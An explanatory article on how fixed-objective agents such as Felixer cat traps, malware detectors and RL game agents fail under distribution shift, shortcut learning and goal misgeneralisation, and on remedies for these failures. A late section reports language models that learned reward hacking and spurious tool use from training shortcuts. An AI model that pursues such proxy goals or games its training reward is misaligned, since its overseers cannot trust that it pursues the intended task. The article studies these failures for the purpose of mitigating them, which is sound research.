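# How Autonomous Systems Built to Neutralise a Fixed Target Cope When the Target Changes

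## What is a fixed-objective agent, and how can its target change?

A malware detector inspects each app a user tries to install and blocks any that resemble known malicious software. Australian conservation managers place a device called the Felixer beside animal tracks. It measures passing animals with lasers and squirts poison gel onto any with the build and stride of a feral cat.

Both are fixed-objective agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal set before deployment and do not revise that goal in use. Here the goal is to neutralise a target, meaning the kind of thing the designers intend the system to block, remove or kill. Weed-killing robots, spam filters and some weapons are also fixed-objective agents. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes autonomous weapons in terms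 that also fit the robots and filters. A weapon strikes when sensor data match a generalised "target profile", and the user does not choose, or even know, the particular thing it will hit.

"Fixed" means that the system does not change its own rule, though people can change it. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-month desert trial during which the manufacturer upgraded the firmware 11 times. Between upgrades, each unit kept applying the rule it had.

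### From sensor to action

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In the Felixer, laser range-finders sense an animal up to 4 metres away. The controller turns their readings into measurable features such as height, belly clearance and walking speed, then compares these with preset limits. If they all fit, it ejects the gel. *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) reports that the comparison takes 150 milliseconds and the trigger under 40, which is too little time for a person to look first. *Targeting people* (2019), by the disarmament group Article 36, describes weapons with the same parts: sensors, algorithms that sort the data by pre-encoded profiles, and actuators that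 apply force without a person evaluating the data.

That chain includes a definition of the target, set before the system encounters its first real animal or app. In the early Felixers, the definition is a hand-written rule. Read and colleagues defined a target as an animal between 230 and 460 millimetres tall, more than 250 millimetres long, with more than 60 millimetres of clearance under its belly. In practice, the animal has to break two "activation" beams at once, leave two "blocking" beams unbroken, and move at a pace that suits a cat's gait. Anyone can read such a rule and work out that it excludes a wombat, because the wombat's short legs put its belly in the way of the lower blocking beam.

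A learned detector gets its definition of the target from training labels. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) assembled about a million Android apps for testing malware detectors. It labelled an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as benign if none did, and it excluded apps flagged by one to three. A detector trained on those labels learns to reproduce the engines' verdicts from permissions, programming-interface calls and similar features, without being given a definition of malice. Newer Felixers also partly fit this category because they add a camera-based AI system to the lasers, according to PestSmart, an Australian pest-control website.

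In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect points, the reward defines the target. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, and gave it 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The reward shapes the training, but the agent put into use afterwards is a policy, a mapping from the picture on the screen to the next move.

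### The target, its features and the learned rule

People easily confuse the target the designers intend, the features that stand in for it, and the rule the system ends up applying.

Managers want to remove feral cats, which live wild and hunt native animals. Lasers can't measure whether a cat does either, but they can measure its shape and movement. According to DBCA, Western Australia's conservation department, these help identify feral cats because they have a higher shoulder and belly line than many native animals of similar size, and a different gait. But other animals can share these features. In photo-only tests, Read and colleagues' devices classed a small pug as a target. A pet cat would fit even better, because the rule doesn't separate pets from ferals. The researchers solved that problem through placement, by keeping the devices at least 5 kilometres from any house.

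Designers know the rules they write by hand, but training selects whatever rule scores well on the training data, and several rules may score equally well. In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent reached it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct and the coin was visible on the screen, but the policy amounted to "go right". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result. Position was a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the target in the training data but does not define it. This failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal.

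In a maze experiment from the same work, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The agent learned the wrong rule only if the designers meant lines rather than yellow things, and the training data could not have settled which they meant.

### Kinds of shift

Write x for the features of a case and y for its correct label, "target" or "not a target". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each combination occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use:

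P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, proposed this definition after finding half a dozen names for the same idea. Cases that are unlike the training data are out of distribution; the rest are in distribution. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y),

where P(y|x) means the probability of the label given the features. The usual kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

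**Covariate shift** occurs when P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. In pest control, suppose a ranger moves a Felixer from a narrow path, where cats cross the beams squarely, to open ground, where many cross at a slant. These are still cats, but the rule rejects them because the gel might not land properly, so the device lets more cats through. Six of the 12 cats that Read and colleagues' devices failed to identify had walked past at a sharp angle. Under pure covariate shift, a fixed rule is as accurate on each kind of case as before, but its overall error rises when the cases it handles badly become more common.

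**Label shift**, or base-rate shift, occurs when P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, so targets become rarer or more common but look the same. Cats accounted for 4.5% of the records in the first of Pedler and colleagues' trial areas, 10.5% in the second, and 0.4% in a fenced reserve that cats had occasionally broken into. By Bayes' rule, the same sensor reading is weaker evidence of a cat where cats are rare. In the reserve, the devices fired twice, once at a cat and once at a greater bilby, a threatened marsupial. Two shots are too few to prove much, and the reserve also had a different mix of wildlife and different device settings, so this is not a pure case of label shift, which is seldom found at field sites.

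In **concept shift**, P(y|x) changes for some reason other than the base rate, so the same features now call for a different answer. If the Felixer is placed beside a village, the height, clearance and gait that used to mean "feral cat" will often belong to somebody's pet. A decision on paper can have the same effect, for instance if a government took foxes off its list of pests. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate this as the hardest of the standard kinds of shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) agrees, on the grounds that the change is external to the learning procedure and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this sort. If P(x) stays the same, the sensor readings look the same as before, and only someone who checks the labels can discover the change.

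**A new class** of object can appear that was absent from the training data. In *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) took the device to Tasmania and set it to a non-lethal mode, because Tasmanian devils and quolls overlap with feral cats in size, habitat and behaviour. The South Australian trials behind the original rule had recorded no devils. The rule has no category for devils but must still classify each one as a target or a non-target.

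Papers disagree about which kind of shift new classes represent. Hodge and colleagues treat them as label shift, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) as concept shift, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) as "feature shift", its name for covariate shift. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) show that the notation cannot be used to settle this. For features that never occurred in training, the training value of P(y|x) is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to ask whether it has changed. They instead match training cases with new ones so that the total distance is as small as possible, then average how much the labels differ within the matched pairs. This gives concept shift a definite value even when the two sets of cases do not overlap.

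Papers also differ on whether the definition of covariate shift depends on causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where the features cause the label, as a cardholder's behaviour makes a transaction fraudulent. Being a cat causes the body shape, so under their scheme the slanting cats above are an example of concept shift. Hodge and colleagues and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) define the kinds of shift by the probabilities alone. Usage also varies for "drift", which is distribution shift that builds up over time after deployment. Malware researchers use the term "concept drift", which Haque and colleagues apply to gradual shifts in the distribution of features, whether or not P(y|x) has changed.

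### Where the change comes from

Time is the most common cause of change. Android's programming interfaces change and developers change their habits, so a detector trained on old apps has to classify apps that are built differently. Hardware also ages. Hodge and colleagues mention camera mountings that degrade and begin to vibrate, which alters the features even though the world outside stays the same.

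Moving an agent to a new place can change its conditions as much in a day as years in one place would. In *The bush turkey among the cats*, Reardon-Smith (2025) describes watching a ranger in a Queensland rainforest repeatedly drag a shovel across damp earth until the ground was level enough for a Felixer. Sloping ground can interfere with detection. At one of Read and colleagues' sites, the device's lower blocking beam struck the slope, and the device failed to identify five cats.

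The third cause is that the target reacts. Haque and colleagues cite SoumniBot, an Android trojan that scrambles its manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, so that detectors cannot analyse it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that this sort of adversary can introduce any kind of shift.

A mismatch can also exist from the first day of use, even if the world hasn't changed, because of how researchers gathered the data. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps in each year so that their detectors would have enough malware to learn from. Earlier studies had used nine benign apps for each malicious one. A detector trained on the balanced set would face a label shift as soon as it was deployed among mostly harmless apps.

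### Counting the errors

A detector's miss rate is the share of real targets that it fails to act on, and its false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it treats as targets. Pedler and colleagues' counts give a worked example, with cats and foxes as the targets.

| What passed | Device fired | Device did not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or fox | 293 | 855 | 1,148 |
| Anything else | 11 | 16,266 | 16,277 |
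| Total | 304 | 17,121 | 17,425 |

The miss rate is 855 / 1,148, or 74.5%. The false-alarm rate is 11 / 16,277, or 0.07%. (The second row includes 675 images of unknown animals or with too much exposure to read, so the true number of misses may be a little higher.)

The F1 score combines both errors in one figure:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) = 586 / (586 + 855 + 11) ≈ 0.40

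F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is designed to exclude correct decisions not to fire. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, includes them. It is 95% for this table, but a device that never fired would have an accuracy of 93% and an F1 of zero.

F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, even when one does more harm than the other. It also depends on the base rate, so label shift alone can lower it. If there were a tenth as many cats and foxes, and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the share of shots that hit the wrong thing would rise from under 4% to about 27%. F1 would fall even though the device had become no worse at telling animals apart.

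Both errors do more harm when the system acts than when it only reports. In photo-only mode, the pug produced one wrong log entry, and the researchers could look up which beam it had failed to break. In firing mode, the same decision delivers a dose of poison that nobody can take back. When the system misses a target, someone reading its reports may still find the cat in the other pictures. But a machine that works unattended is often the only safeguard, so after a miss the cat walks on or the app installs. Every unit with the same firmware applies the same rule, so a mistake in the rule repeats wherever its conditions recur.

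Operators can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. The Felixers in the desert trial had a "conservative" mode, which fires less at everything, and a more permissive "standard" mode. They fired on 0.41% of kangaroo passes in conservative mode and 2.25% in standard mode. The New South Wales parks service insisted on conservative mode for the first 24 months, accepting that the Felixers would miss more cats so that they would poison fewer kangaroos.

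## Why does a system that passed its tests miss a changed target?

Developers usually test a detector on cases set aside before training. Those cases come from the same places and period as the training data, so a feature that always accompanied the target in training accompanies it in the test too. A detector that relies on the wrong feature can therefore get a perfect score.

### Two features that always agree

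Take a weed-killing machine that records two features of each plant, leaf shape and colour. Each feature is +1 if it matches the weed and −1 if it doesn't. In the training data, every weed matches on both features and every crop plant on neither. Suppose that training produces the rule

score = 0.3 × shape + 0.7 × colour

and that the machine sprays any plant with a score above zero. Then the weed turns a different colour, perhaps in a dry season, and the farmer plants a new crop variety that happens to have the weed's old colour.

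| Plant | Shape | Colour | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weed, as in training | +1 | +1 | +1.0 | Sprayed, correctly |
| Crop, as in training | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | Spared, correctly |
| Weed in a new colour | +1 | −1 | −0.4 | Missed |
| Crop in the weed's old colour | −1 | +1 | +0.4 | Sprayed by mistake |

The machine misses the recoloured weed and sprays the new crop because it weights colour heavily. Moving the threshold won't help much, because it can fix only one of these errors. With a threshold below −0.4, the machine catches the weed but still sprays the crop. It spares the crop if the threshold is above +0.4, but then it still misses the weed.

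With the weights swapped, 0.7 for shape and 0.3 for colour, the machine would get all four plants right. But the training data gives no reason to choose that rule, because both rules score every training weed 1.0 and every training crop −1.0, as does any other pair of weights that adds up to 1. When many rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers for cases outside it, the problem is called underspecification.

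Shortcut learning overlaps with underspecification but isn't identical to it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. In training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in use it carries none. By that definition, colour in the weed example isn't spurious, because shape alone identifies every training weed. The two features agree perfectly, so training gives the learner no reason to prefer either. Colour would be spurious if the camera misread some leaf shapes and colour helped identify those plants. Even a perfect learner would then use colour, because doing so would reduce its training error.

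*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. In the looser sense, colour in the weed example is still a shortcut, even though it gives the same information as shape. Real detectors have relied on a ruler in the photograph to label a skin lesion malignant, on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies, and on an app's package name to recognise malware.

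### What tips the balance

When several rules fit the data equally well, something in the learning process determines which one the system learns. Researchers call this tendency to learn some rules rather than others the learner's inductive bias.

Chance can be part of the reason. Neural networks and many simpler models learn by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly nudges each one in the direction that reduces the error. In the weed example, shape and colour have the same value in every training case, so each nudge changes both weights by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. If shape starts at 0 and colour at 0.4, and training stops when the weights add up to 1, they finish at 0.3 and 0.7. If the starting values are swapped, the machine learns the better rule, which relies more on shape.

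The system also relies more on a stronger signal. Suppose both weights start at zero, but the camera records colour as ±1.5 and shape as ±1. The weight on colour then grows 1.5 times as fast and multiplies a number 1.5 times as large, so colour contributes 2.25 times as much as shape, or 69% of the score, although it is no better at identifying weeds.

Larger networks also favour features that are simple to compute. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a small two-layer network. The true label depends on whether exactly one of two properties is present, so neither property predicts it alone. An added spurious feature predicts the label directly but imperfectly. During training, this feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks learn a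 shortcut more easily the more closely it correlates with the true label.

In principle, a few training cases that separate the features fix the problem. Suppose that colour indicates the wrong answer in 1% of the training cases. The best possible rule then ignores colour, but the 0.3/0.7 rule is still right 99% of the time, both on the training data and on any test set drawn from the same source. If training minimises the squared error, gradient descent corrects the gap between the weights 99 times more slowly than their sum, because the output depends on the gap in only one case in a hundred. A developer who stops training when accuracy levels off could easily stop too soon.

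### Agents that stay competent

An agent makes a long series of decisions, so it can lose its skills as well as mistake its target. If its surroundings change, it may stop functioning, which researchers call a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this by altering the contrast of the image their CoinRun agent receives. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong target.

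*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that fails in both ways. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and during training it had a partner that always took the correct route. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that took a wrong route, it followed that partner expertly around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. The agent received the penalties as input, so it had the information it needed to stop.

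Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact formal definition. Let R be the intended reward and R′ some other reward. Write π for the agent's policy, and π_R and π_R′ for policies that maximise R and R′. The agent misgeneralises if

in training: π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R

in the new setting: π ≈ π_R′, but π_R′ ≉ π_R

where ≈ means "behaves much the same as". In training, nobody can tell from its behaviour which reward the agent maximises. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that this is enough to make the failure possible. If two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge sharply in some new one, then a training process that guarantees only a capable agent with the right training behaviour may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof doesn't establish how often that happens.

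Someone can invent a reward that any behaviour maximises, however aimless it is, so the definition needs a safeguard. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the system's path. One is that the path came from an "agent" heading for a goal, averaged over a list of possible goals. The other is that it came from a "device" that maps what is in front of it to a move. They tested this on artificial paths in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The probability of "agent" was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The method separates the two failures cleanly in a small grid, but the researchers concede that it soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, where nobody can list all the plausible goals.

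### The coin experiment

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the CoinRun paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. Random levels prevent an agent from succeeding by memorising a few routes, so it has to learn to recognise the objects in the game (*Understanding RL Vision*). The agents therefore learned robust skills for dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles, but they didn't learn the intended goal because the coin never moved.

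An agent running to the right often bumps into the coin even after the coin has been moved, so how badly the agent fails depends on what counts as success. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

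Koch and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, interpreted this as showing that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to prevent the failure in this game. Varying the coin's position within only part of each level can also work. DeepMind's recordings, *coinrun videos*, show an agent that trained with the coin somewhere in the last fifth of each level and then collected it wherever it was placed.

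### A thousand agents in a small maze

In the maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead of a red line. This looks like evidence that networks prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents and evaluating them in more than 10 million episodes.

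The researchers first fixed a flaw in the original software, which shrank each picture before the agent received it. The shrinking made the lines vanish about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers redrew both objects and used mazes of 5 by 5 squares without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained still went for the gem.

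Next they trained 100 agents the same way, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

The explanation is that the network receives the picture as three grids, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line shows up in both of those grids, and an agent can use either one to find it. If it uses the green grid, a green line looks like the object it trained on and a red line is invisible, while the reverse is true if it uses the red grid. When given a red line and a green line against a black background, the agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice in that test accounted for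 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Most of the apparent preference for colour or shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of colour channel, though the rest remains unexplained.

Some agents had stranger preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line but was still fully competent. A developer who trains a single agent cannot tell from its training score whether it has a similarly odd preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite similar results by D'Amour and colleagues, who retrained models in several fields with new random seeds and got the same test scores but different performance outside the training distribution.

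More recent work is also evidence against a general preference for colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, and found that shape usually had more influence than colour. They attribute this to the type of network they used. So designers can't assume that a detector will rely on the same feature that mattered in another experiment.

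### Wrong goal or poor detector?

One could object that none of these agents has a goal in any interesting sense. On this view, the maze agent has a poor detector, which responds to brightness in one colour channel, and it heads for whatever triggers the detector. Calling this a goal would make the behaviour sound more dramatic without adding any information.

Evidence from inside the CoinRun agent gives the objection some support. Its network has two outputs, a policy that picks the next move and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Koch and colleagues gave the network 950 images and found that the critic's estimate rose near the end of a level, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall, but the policy moved the agent through it in all 114 cases. If the agent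 had a single stored goal of reaching the wall, it would have stopped there. Its behaviour is closer to a habit of moving right.

Other evidence supports describing these agents in terms of goals. The sphere-visiting agent received its penalties directly and ignored them, so better sensing wouldn't obviously have helped. Brown and Young found that their agents' choices were fairly consistent. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects it had never seen together, gave each object a score, and used the scores to predict choices they hadn't used to calculate them. The predictions matched the object the agent chose more often 89.7% of the time. Training didn't require this consistency, because the agents had trained with only one object per maze. If a short list of preferences predicts behaviour in hundreds of new situations, it is a useful description whether or not the network stores anything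 like it.

Langosco and colleagues classify a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent acts towards some goal but earns little of the intended reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and counts it as capable if a little extra tuning is enough to make it succeed. An agent that would have to learn from scratch what a coin looks like does not meet this requirement, so its failure is one of capability.

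Armstrong and colleagues ran a test close to this one on CoinRun. After the usual 200 million training steps, they trained an agent for another 100,000 steps, only 0.05% more, using a better estimate of the reward. It then turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored. This suggests the agent already had most of the skills it needed, so "wrong goal" is a fair label for it. The label has weaker support for the maze agents, because some of them got lost when the line was blue and so missing from the colour channels they relied on.

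The distinction between losing capabilities and learning the wrong target matters for a machine that moves about in search of targets. A weeding robot that loses its capabilities might stop in the middle of a row, while one that keeps them but has learned the wrong target could drive accurately from one crop plant to the next. Koch and colleagues argue on these grounds that competence makes learning the wrong target more dangerous. The distinction hardly matters for a Felixer or a malware detector, which makes one decision about each animal or app, so a wrong decision means poor detection.

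### Remedies and their limits

The obvious remedy is to vary the training so that the intended target and its stand-ins don't always appear together, and to include changes that the agent itself will cause. In a simple game from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields, which destroyed the monsters chasing it. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In longer tests they destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had also practised with no monsters left, and didn't make this mistake. A system built to eliminate something may likewise need to train with no targets left, because its own success makes the target rare.

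Varied training fails if the informative cases are too rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse still headed for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10% of training levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% in a third game, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

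They also proved why this happens. Suppose a level is "telling" if the wrong goal leads to bad results there, α is the share of training levels that are telling, and the total reward in each level is scaled to between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each telling level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the best possible average reward. If α ≤ ε, the agent with the wrong goal falls within that margin, so training can produce it.

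Their alternative is to minimise the worst case. Define an agent's regret in a level as

regret = best achievable reward − reward the agent gets

A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and adds them to training. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret exactly when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary gives it more of those levels. In the researchers' basic setting, a perfect policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in use.

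In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels were telling. But the adversary has to be able to find or build a telling level, and it needs a roughly accurate estimate of the best achievable reward. In the keys-and-chests game, those estimates were so poor that one regret-based method did worse than ordinary random training. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in every level, and it covers only levels the designers made possible. For example, a simulator for the Felixer would have to include Tasmanian devils before an adversary could reveal that the rule might confuse them with cats.

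Armstrong and colleagues instead had the system keep more than one hypothesis about the reward. Their agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, without reward. An algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, which amounted to "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person looked at one typical image for each and chose "get the coin". After a little more training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A "prudent" version pursued the average of both candidates without human help and got the coin in 65.4% of levels. It is a simple case of an agent that remains uncertain about its reward.

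A single human choice produced real gains, but the algorithm is proprietary and the researchers tested it on one game. It also needs images from the changed environment and time to retrain before the agent acts, and it can only help if the right reward is among the candidates. Someone would have to show the weed-killing machine the recoloured weeds before a person could choose which feature matters.

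Readable rules let people catch some mistakes without any new data. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which a person can check line by line. In one game, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and tests confirmed this when the agent got stuck after the goal or lava was moved. The Felixer's hand-written rule has the same advantage of being readable, but learned trees offer it only for problems that a tree of manageable size can handle.

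Retraining on the new target may not erase the old one. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents on one object and then on another. The agents still valued features of the first object, even if the second didn't share them. If the two objects did share a feature, the agents relied on it more heavily and learned less about the new features. In the weed example, a machine trained on "this leaf shape, green" and then on "this leaf shape, red" might learn little about red. The study used one type of network, one kind of maze and one seed per agent, so the size of these effects could well differ elsewhere.

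### The same failure in language models

The coin and maze experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used small networks in simple games. They are still the standard illustration of goal misgeneralisation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment to explain it. Recent studies have reproduced the effect in language models, which start with far more knowledge of the world than a maze agent.

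*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models from several families on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always option A. Every training label was correct, but the models learned to choose by position instead of by answer. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the change, though unevenly.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In one run, every factual question but no mathematics problem carried a label that looked like a reference to a web index. The label had no bearing on whether a search was necessary. When the researchers later attached it to school-level mathematics problems, the model searched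 the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a test that marked only the final answers would have missed the change in behaviour almost entirely.

The effect appeared only when the label and the task were strongly linked. When the cue was instead an instruction about how to format the answer, the effect on harder mathematics problems was 21.7 percentage points if the cue always accompanied factual questions in training and 11.7 points if it accompanied them 80% of the time, but it disappeared at 70%.

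Labels that suggested programming had no comparable effect on the use of Python. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never got better at the mathematics problems, whereas its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. They conclude that an agent may become more prone to shortcuts as it masters a tool. If so, more capable systems may not outgrow the problem, but the evidence comes from only one tool that the agent mastered and one that it didn't.

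Yang and colleagues also found a remedy. A second language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. The needless searches almost disappeared, and accuracy didn't fall. This method checks how the agent reaches its answer as well as the answer itself, and it depends on a judge that doesn't share the agent's shortcut. They trained only one agent per condition, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary with the random seed. In the maze experiments, changing the seed was enough to change the agents' preferences.

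## What happens when the target changes in response to the system?

The weed-killing machine described earlier missed weeds that had changed colour in a dry season. The machine can also cause weeds to change. It kills the weeds it recognises, and the ones it misses set seed. If those plants pass on the traits that hid them, next year's weeds will be harder for the machine to recognise.

Weeds that happen to look more like the crop escape more often and leave more offspring. No plant changes its appearance in order to escape, so a weed population needs inherited variation in appearance before it can change, and the change takes generations.

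Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors can find out what gets through, deliberately alter one message or program, and copy the change to all the others the same day. But they won't disguise something if they would lose more than they gain by doing so.

### How fast lookalikes take over

Suppose that 1% of the weeds in a field closely resemble the crop. Each season, 60% of these lookalikes survive the machine, compared with 5% of the other weeds. Survivors all reproduce equally, and every seedling takes after its parent. If p is the lookalikes' share in one season, their share in the next is

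p′ = 0.60p / (0.60p + 0.05(1 − p))

The ratio of lookalikes to other weeds grows by a factor of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 each season. The table adds two assumptions, a starting population of 10,000 weeds and ten seedlings per survivor.

| | Lookalikes | Other weeds | Total | Lookalikes' share | Miss rate in the coming season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% | 6% |
| After 1 season | 600 | 4,950 | 5,550 | 11% | 11% |
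| After 2 seasons | 3,600 | 2,475 | 6,075 | 59% | 38% |
| After 3 seasons | 21,600 | 1,238 | 22,838 | 95% | 57% |

After one season, the field has little more than half as many weeds as it had at the start. Two seasons later, it has more than twice as many as at the start, and the machine misses most of them. The machine still misses 60% of lookalikes and 5% of other weeds, as it did on the first day.

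The speed of the takeover depends on the ratio between the two survival rates. If an upgrade let the machine kill 99.9% of ordinary weeds but did nothing about lookalikes, the ratio would rise from 12 to 600, and lookalikes would make up 86% of the weeds after a single season. Greater accuracy on the familiar target therefore speeds up the takeover. Rarity doesn't delay it for long. Even if only one weed in a million were a lookalike, the share would reach 75% after six seasons at the original ratio of 12, provided the field had at least one to begin with.

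Imperfect inheritance slows the process. In a crude model, only half of each season's gain carries over to the next generation, perhaps because lookalikes cross with ordinary plants. The share of lookalikes then rises from 1% to 6%, 24% and 52% over three successive seasons, and takes seven seasons to reach 95%. Seeds that lie in the soil for years before sprouting also slow the process, because their parents may have grown before the machine arrived.

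If the farmer also uses a second method that kills 90% of all weeds, whatever they look like, both survival rates fall to a tenth of what they were. Lookalikes are still 12 times as likely to survive as other weeds, so they still make up 95% of the weeds within three seasons. But the field then contains about 23 weeds instead of 22,838, and the number of lookalikes falls by 40% each season instead of growing sixfold. If the farmer replaces the machine with the second method every other year, lookalikes take five seasons to reach 95%, because their share rises only in the years when the machine runs.

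The second method has to recognise weeds in a different way or work without recognising them. If the farmer runs the same detector twice and its mistakes are independent, 36% of lookalikes and 0.25% of other weeds survive both passes. Lookalikes are then 144 times as likely to survive as other weeds, so their share changes as much in one season as it did in two with one pass per season.

### Weeds that resemble crops

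The Soviet plant biologist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that weeds on early farms changed in response to weeding. He compared cultivated oats and rye with their wild relatives and concluded that both crops descended from weeds (Williams, 2020, *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry*). Over generations, these weeds came to resemble wheat because farmers were less likely to pull up the plants that looked like it.

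Williams reports a genomic study of barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, in which Longjiang Fan of Zhejiang University and his colleagues concluded that hand weeding had driven the grass to evolve to look like rice. This supports the mechanism, although people selected the weeds by eye and hand, and a camera could select faster or slower.

McElroy (2017), in *Vavilovian Mimicry*, describes three parties to such a case: a model (the crop), a mimic (the weed) and an operator (a person, animal or machine) that tries to tell them apart. McElroy proposes counting herbicides as operators too, since a resistant weed survives the chemical just as the crop does. Barnyard grass is a mimic in both the original sense and this broader one. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* compared 737 samples of barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 rice-growing countries and found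 several mutations that make the weeds resistant to herbicides.

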